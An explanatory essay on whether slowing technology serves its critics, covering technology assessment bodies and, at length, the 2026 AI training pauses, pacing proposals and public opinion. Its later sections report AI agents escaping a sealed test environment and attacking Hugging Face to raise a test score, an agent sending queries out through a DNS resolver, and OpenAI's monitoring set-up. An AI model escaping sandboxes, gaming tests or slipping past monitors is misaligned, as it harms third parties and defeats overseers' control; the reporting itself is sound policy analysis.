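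Campanella expects today's lawyers, doctors and architects to behave similarly, and notes that their professional associations descend from the guilds. Members of these associations won't all benefit equally. A guild's richest masters often shaped its policies to benefit themselves, and partners in a law firm may welcome software that drafts contracts because it replaces their junior colleagues.

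Doctors will probably insist on making the final decision when software helps with a diagnosis. That could protect patients, doctors' incomes or both, and the doctors' motives wouldn't show which. A more useful question is whether doctors could pass the test proposed for the software. If regulators demand that software make fewer mistakes than doctors do, patients will go without software that is as good as a doctor and cheaper.

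### Do critics want what the public wants?

Critics with no trade to defend are accused instead of defending their own tastes. The engineer Samuel Florman made this charge in the 1970s against writers he called "antitechnologists". Technology Liberation Front's *Samuel Florman & the Continuing Battle over Technological Progress* (2022) quotes his complaint about their "persistent disregard of the average person's sentiments". These writers said that technology forces people to consume things they do not really want. Florman answered that people want a house with some grass around it, away from shops and work, for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. If he is right, a slowdown would let a few intellectuals override the preferences of millions of consumers.

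This is a fair complaint about critics who look down on popular tastes, but many critics are workers, neighbours or customers. Purchases also show only some of what people want. Someone in Cincinnati in 1923 could buy a car and still want every car to have a speed governor, a wish they could express by voting but not by shopping. The city's voters rejected governors by a wide margin, so Florman had a point about critics misjudging the public, even on a question that couldn't be settled by what people bought.

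### Too many people who can say no

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson share many of the aims of American regulation, but argue in *Abundance* (2025) that its procedures now block things the country needs. In the 1960s and 1970s, reformers such as Ralph Nader won citizens new ways to challenge companies and the government, often in court. Each procedure had a good reason, but together they let many different groups delay a block of flats, a railway or a power line. Californians voted in 2008 to fund a high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and more than 15 years later it had carried no passengers.

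Separate vetoes can together block most projects, even if no single body seems obstructive. To take invented numbers, suppose a project needs approval from ten bodies, and each independently approves nine projects in ten. Only about 35% of projects will get through.

Most of the examples in *Abundance* are things people already know how to build and whose effects they understand fairly well. People learn little from delaying them, so the book is weaker evidence about new technologies with unknown harms. Its point about vetoes still applies to those technologies. A homeowner who wants to keep house prices high can block new flats by citing traffic or wildlife, whether or not the objection is sincere. If the homeowner had only a right to a hearing and a reasoned reply, they would have to persuade somebody.

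### Offices and panels that assess technology

Several countries have tried to give critics a regular way to influence decisions without giving each of them a veto. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, partly because members were tired of relying on the president's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains how the office worked. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies. Committee chairs could request a study, which staff wrote with help from contractors and outside advisers. The studies compared options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 publications before Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

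Some of this work probably affected laws. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, used to pay for treating pneumonia but not for the vaccine against one of its common causes, pneumococcal disease. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1980* (1981) says that the office's analysis showed that the vaccine was clearly cost-effective, and that Congress voted to cover it at the end of 1980. This is the office's own account, and Congress might have passed the bill anyway.

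Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment typically took more than a year, and a former chairman of the House science committee complained that many appeared well after members had made their decisions. Slowing a technology would have helped only if Congress had also been willing to wait for the studies. A six-month pause would have ended before a typical study did. Republicans also accused the office of bias, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. When they won control of Congress, they closed it, saying that other agencies could do the same work.

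The office's critics and its former staff also disagreed about how well it had listened to the public. It consulted representatives of organised groups, which were the most likely to have lobbyists already. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) proposed combining expert analysis with panels of ordinary citizens, a method Denmark had used since 1987.

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, called these panels consensus conferences. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a panel of 12 to 16 people spent two weekends preparing, then questioned interest groups and policymakers at a public conference. The panel wrote its own report. According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, experts could correct factual errors but had no influence over the panel's opinions. The report went to members of parliament.

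The first conference discussed gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament then decided not to fund genetic work on animals in a research programme, which is the clearest sign of influence. The influence of a later conference on genetically modified food is less clear. In March 1999, its panel of 14 citizens asked for strict regulation rather than a ban, full information for consumers, protection against monopolies, and enough public research for regulators to know as much as manufacturers. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) has no information on how far new policies reflected this advice. Three months after the conference, Denmark joined the European halt on approvals. The panel may have encouraged this, but it is unlikely to explain why Greece and Luxembourg did the same.

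The panel partly answers Florman. Its fourteen members, none of them campaigners, thought that modified food offered few or no advantages at the time but accepted that it might offer some later. They wanted more control than the companies did, but less than the campaigners who opposed the crops altogether.

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. Joss concluded that consensus conferences can help elected politicians assess a technology but cannot replace them, and are more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society. So the conferences probably work best where critics are already well organised. The Danish government dissolved the Danish Board of Technology, which ran the conferences, in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

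Constructive technology assessment starts earlier, while engineers are still designing. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer suggest that people developing a robot for nursing homes should work with patients, relatives, nurses and insurers. This would probably improve the robot, but it is only a suggestion. They have firmer evidence about research funding. From 2015 a European project asked more than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries what future they wanted, and turned the answers into 23 research topics. The European Commission took up some of these topics in its plans for 2018–20, which influenced what scientists would study without delaying anything.

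Trials in real places can give critics something specific to challenge. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer mention Toronto, where in 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans for a waterfront district with self-driving shuttles and delivery robots. Residents objected to the sensors and to the company's plans for the data. In October 2019 the public agency in charge restricted the project to 12 acres, and the company gave up its proposal for a new body to control the data. It abandoned the whole project in 2020, blaming the economy. The critics had used the two years well, but it also helped that a public agency owned land the company needed.

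Similar discussions about AI have begun. In 2024 Belgium's government asked 60 randomly chosen people to spend three weekends discussing the future of AI in the European Union. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited companies including Meta and Microsoft for a public forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. Participants in such a forum answer the same questions before and after talking to each other and to experts, so researchers can measure how their opinions change. An effect on products is harder to trace, because the companies can decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

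### Does slower mean wiser?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who want to slow AI assume a slower society will make wiser decisions but can name almost no mechanism that would produce them. He believes American institutions are getting worse, and that Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If so, a delay of five or ten years could leave the hardest decisions to a less competent government. He would rather improve institutions directly, with officials who understand what they regulate and companies run by engineers.

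Landau-Taylor is right that time does nothing by itself, as the pause in sales of leaded petrol showed. His claim of general decline has less support, since he offers a ranking of presidents and no measurements. Some relevant institutions have grown. In 2019 Congress's audit office opened a division for science and technology and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Hiring and training analysts takes years, so slowing a technology would also help anyone following his advice.

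Many people who want to slow AI mainly want time for technical research on how to make AI systems safe. One participant in an online discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* calls this research the central justification for the case for slowing AI and says that Landau-Taylor ignores it. Unlike good government, technical knowledge accumulates, because a sound method for testing AI systems will still be available even if a competent administration loses the next election.

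That is a good reply if the research applies to the systems people eventually build. Another participant doubts that most current research would make far more capable systems safe. Knowledge of how to build powerful AI also accumulates, and Landau-Taylor points out that better algorithms would let people do more with whatever computers a ban still allowed.

The outcome therefore depends on the speed of safety research relative to the speed of development. Suppose that at the present pace, developers will build a dangerous system in ten years, and researchers need 15 years to learn how to control it. (These numbers are also invented.) If a slowdown halves the speed of development but does not affect safety research, the system arrives after 20 years, five years after researchers have learned how to control it. If the slowdown halves both speeds, the system still arrives after 20 years, but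 researchers need 30 years to learn how to control it. A slowdown could affect both if safety researchers need the newest systems for their experiments or depend on the developers for their pay.

An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, gives a different answer in the same discussion. The organiser argues that an international treaty would require the public to understand AI, politicians to resist the companies' lobbying, and governments to agree on how to check each other's compliance, and that a society that had managed all this would be better placed to handle AI. If so, much of the benefit would come from the campaign, and some would remain even if the pause never happened. In another forum, a commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues more simply that dangerous AI would probably do limited damage first, and that slower development would give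 people longer to notice and fix their mistakes.

### What would help critics more than lobbyists?

Critics can also waste time. The technology writer Sara Watson interviewed 25 people for a report on technology criticism and found that the field lacked a constructive agenda. She wanted critics to propose alternatives and give readers practical ways of living with technology, as well as criticising it. She also found that readers who follow only a few outspoken intellectuals miss much of the best criticism, including work by women and minorities that established publications seldom recognise as criticism.

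An official can do more with a specific proposal, such as fitting steamboats with a valve that the crew can't tamper with, than with a complaint that steamboats are a menace. But a clear proposal can still fail, as the one for speed governors did, and officials shouldn't demand one from everybody. Lucy Deane could see that asbestos dust was hurting workers long before anyone had a good substitute for asbestos. People who are being hurt should only need to describe the harm, and somebody with time and training can then look for a remedy.

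Long delays favor lobbyists, who attend meetings as part of their job, over people such as nurses, who have to give up an evening for each one. So a slowdown is more likely to help critics if it has a timetable, the government pays members of the public for their time, and they can see the developer's data. Cambridge's citizens' board took four months, which gave it time to question both sides without lasting too long for people with jobs to finish.

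Officials should also have to answer a panel's recommendations in public by a fixed date, giving reasons for any they reject. That makes critics harder to ignore but gives none of them a veto to trade for favours. Interested parties could still give evidence, since they often know the technology best, but a firm that profits from delay should have no say in when the delay ends.

Whoever runs this process also needs money that angry politicians cannot easily take away. The American office and the Danish board both depended on public funds, and both lost them. A compulsory levy on the industry, like the one that funded the committee overseeing Britain's premium-rate telephone lines, would be more secure. Firms would have to pay it whatever the committee decided, and unlike the Ethyl Corporation, they could not choose the scientists.

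## Can AI be slowed for its critics' sake?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, twice stopped training some of its most capable AI models between July and October 2026. Anthropic also stopped some training for several weeks. For more than three years, outsiders had been asking AI companies to do this, but both companies stopped only after their own models had broken into other people's computers.

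### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

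No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk started an AI company the same year. In May 2023 TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any specific action. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test new models. In 2026 one of the institute's tests helped cause Anthropic's pause, so the warnings of 2023 may have had a delayed effect.

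Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants AI to advance more slowly but thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Gans's point that some harms appear only through use supports his view. But training inspectors and deciding who should have the power to stop a company did not require a dangerous model, and AI companies were still working on both in late 2026.

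In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it, whereas the 2023 letter had set a period of months. The statement included no method for measuring public support.

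### Would rivals simply catch up?

Katja Grace had argued for slowing AI before either letter, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone would rather try to design a perfectly good superintelligence than ask anyone to stop building a dangerous one. A slowdown could mean less funding for AI in general, a shift to safer kinds of research, or a halt to some kinds until researchers were confident of their safety. People could achieve it by ordinary means, such as persuading researchers, restricting the supply of chips, or agreeing on precautions as scientists had at Asilomar.

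One of Grace's examples of past restraint shows how harmful it can be. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year.

Grace uses a simple game to answer the usual objection that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a side that builds gives up 1 point. If only one side builds, it takes 10 points from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 points and neither wins any. The table shows the average result for one side.

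| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those levels, each side should do whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back would last if each trusted the other to keep it.

Grace made up the payoffs, and an AI disaster could be far worse than losing a race. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 for each side, holding back together would be best whenever the chance of disaster was above about 8%. But the limit for stopping alone would stay at 90%, because a disaster caused by the rival hurts both sides anyway. So in this game a serious risk is a strong reason to seek an agreement but a weak reason to stop alone. The game also assumes that both sides agree on the risk and that a second builder doesn't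 add to it.

Another objection is that a pause would end in a sudden jump. Companies would go on buying chips and improving their methods, then use everything at once when the pause ended. If the available computing power doubled every year, for example, a three-year pause could end with an eightfold jump in the computing power used. This is a good argument against lifting a limit all at once, but a weaker one against a limit that rises gradually or that also restricts the supply of chips.

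Some opponents add that public pressure will mostly slow the companies that care about safety. The events of 2026 partly support this claim, since the companies known to have paused had disclosed their own failures.

### What did the companies pause in 2026?

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

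OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

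OpenAI used the time to separate its test environments more thoroughly from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

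The new defences failed within five weeks of the announcement. On 20 September an agent working on a search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped its most capable models, this time until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. The second pause ended on 1 October.

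It led to a broader change. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends that developers document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, the company decided to do such training without internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and each model must pass one review before staff use it and another before release.

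Outsiders had a small part in this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were reviewing the July incident for OpenAI. A third group, Transluce, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, which OpenAI had not reported. So independent critics could find what the developer had missed or not disclosed. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, as the makers of leaded petrol had in 1926.

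Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July. In it, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list of signatories, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The letter may have influenced Anthropic, whose announcement mentioned it, but it can't have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, which began more than a week before the letter was published, as soon as the company discovered the attack.

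Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls.

### Who would set the limits, and in what units?

Amodei proposed a more formal arrangement in September. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

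Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, agrees that a race for customers and investors will produce bad outcomes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In June, Axios (2026) had predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had other reasons to slow down too. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with staff in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

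On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on these limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

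A limit needs a unit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means a better model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors.

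Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But he warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies held to a perplexity limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI and Anthropic both identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's incidents.

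In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov, an outside researcher, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would stretch two years of progress to a little under four, with a margin of error from about 2.7 to 5.7 years. Ivanov considers this the most a cap could do, because companies would work harder on everything it didn't cover, and doubts that the result applies to the leading companies.

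Outsiders could test perplexity as a measure of intelligence as soon as OpenAI published it, but it would be up to the companies to agree on the limits. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, including one from a METR employee who thought perplexity was a better measure than computing power but perhaps not the right one.

### What could Congress do?

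A voluntary limit binds only the companies that accept it. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the one proposal that deals directly with pace. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Amodei (2026) supports something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but favoring legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

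Here is how far each plan involves people outside the companies.

| Step | Who decides | Part for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Reviewing incidents; finding unreported ones |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Checking safety practices from inside |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI companies, by agreement | Testing the proposed measure |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Official evaluators; claims by people harmed |

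Only the bill would let anyone outside the industry impose a slower pace. Congress has not yet passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the law would come too late to address that danger, and voluntary limits would have to do so instead.

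### What does the public want?

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

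These majorities are large, and both surveys came before the incidents of 2026. But respondents can agree to a slower pace without giving anything up. A better question would name a drawback, such as a cancer drug arriving three years later. Almost anyone will also agree to wait until something is "proven safe", without having to decide what would count as proof.

People have more direct control over the data centres that AI runs in. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for new ones for a year, and several counties in Georgia imposed similar moratoria. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March 2026, but Congress has not passed it. In April Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor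 vetoed it, partly because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

Local critics have real power over the construction of data centres but almost none over what companies do inside them. Most worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and like the early opponents of nuclear reactors, they can often win a change of site. But a town that refuses a data centre may only move it to the next county, and its council has no way to ask for safer training methods. The refusal also affects a hospital's AI as much as an experiment with dangerous agents.

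### When critics object to the purpose

Some critics would gain little if AI companies did the same work more slowly. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a stand-in for it.

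If a company has a proof that no mathematician understands, delaying its publication by two years does not help. Answering the medallists' objection requires other work, such as explaining why a result is true or helping people learn. Time might matter to young mathematicians choosing a career, as it did to the weavers' children, but a general slowdown of AI would be a very indirect way to help them.

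The medallists are also incumbents, since their reputations rest on solving hard problems, but that doesn't make them wrong. A company wants a result that impresses customers and has little reason to pay for understanding unless mathematicians demand it. The medallists are better placed than a regulator to judge whether a proof explains anything, and universities and journals could act on their advice without slowing AI.

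### Is AI different from earlier technologies?

AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored almost perfectly on the same test 15 months later. Congress, by comparison, took 28 years to pass a strong steamboat law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But the developers themselves responded quickly, and OpenAI halted risky experiments at once in July. It takes longer to create an authority that can act when a developer doesn't want to.

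Competition is an old obstacle to slowing technology, but with AI it crosses national borders. Congress could replace weak state boiler laws with a national one, but no government can legislate for both the United States and China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown at home would give China the lead. It also reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people who have never worked in the industry. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than a limit on AI, but countries would need some such channel before they could check each other's compliance with one.

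Some of the possible harms are also hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. It might also be unable to recover an agent that had copied itself across the internet. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, gradual adoption is better when a technology is powerful and its damage is lasting. The incidents so far were reversible and did limited economic damage, so the argument that AI could do irreversible harm still depends on what more capable models might do.

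Perhaps the most unusual difference is that so many of the people asking for restraint are building the technology. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research also called for limits on their own work, but they depended on public grants and weren't preparing a trillion-dollar share sale. AI developers' warnings deserve attention because developers know things that outsiders can't learn elsewhere, and because they are warning against their own commercial interest in speed. But developers also benefit if the public trusts them to write the rules, so someone else should be able to check them and, if necessary, overrule them.

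The OpenAI pauses are a partial answer to Landau-Taylor's doubt that anybody would use extra time well. Engineers used a few weeks to find and close specific gaps. There is much less evidence that lawmakers or the public used those weeks for anything.

### The case for speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society slowly even if nobody intervenes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products and getting people to use them. They expect adoption to be slow because hospitals, banks and courts have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor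 would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build AI.

If they are right, critics already have time to influence how hospitals and courts use AI, and governments mainly need to keep existing checks. But slow diffusion did not prevent the incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were training and testing unreleased models. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than other customers do. By June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, so better models could speed up AI research long before they reached most offices.

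The strongest case for speed is that AI could help people who are ill now. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI will eventually prevent one death in ten. Each year's delay would then lead to about 6 million more deaths, far more than delaying any single drug would.

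Moving quickly may also be safer in some ways. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers gain the same abilities. A slowdown that restrained only careful companies could waste that advantage.

The same arithmetic can favour delay if AI might kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, losing 6 million lives to a year's delay would be worth it if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. But a delay could raise that chance if it let a reckless rival get ahead, and people would lose the cures without being any safer. Neither side has a reliable estimate of how a year's delay would change the risk.

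A narrower slowdown would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. Governments could limit the training of the most powerful new models while letting doctors and researchers use existing models as soon as they can show that the models work. Patients would still miss out on any discoveries that only a more capable model could have made.
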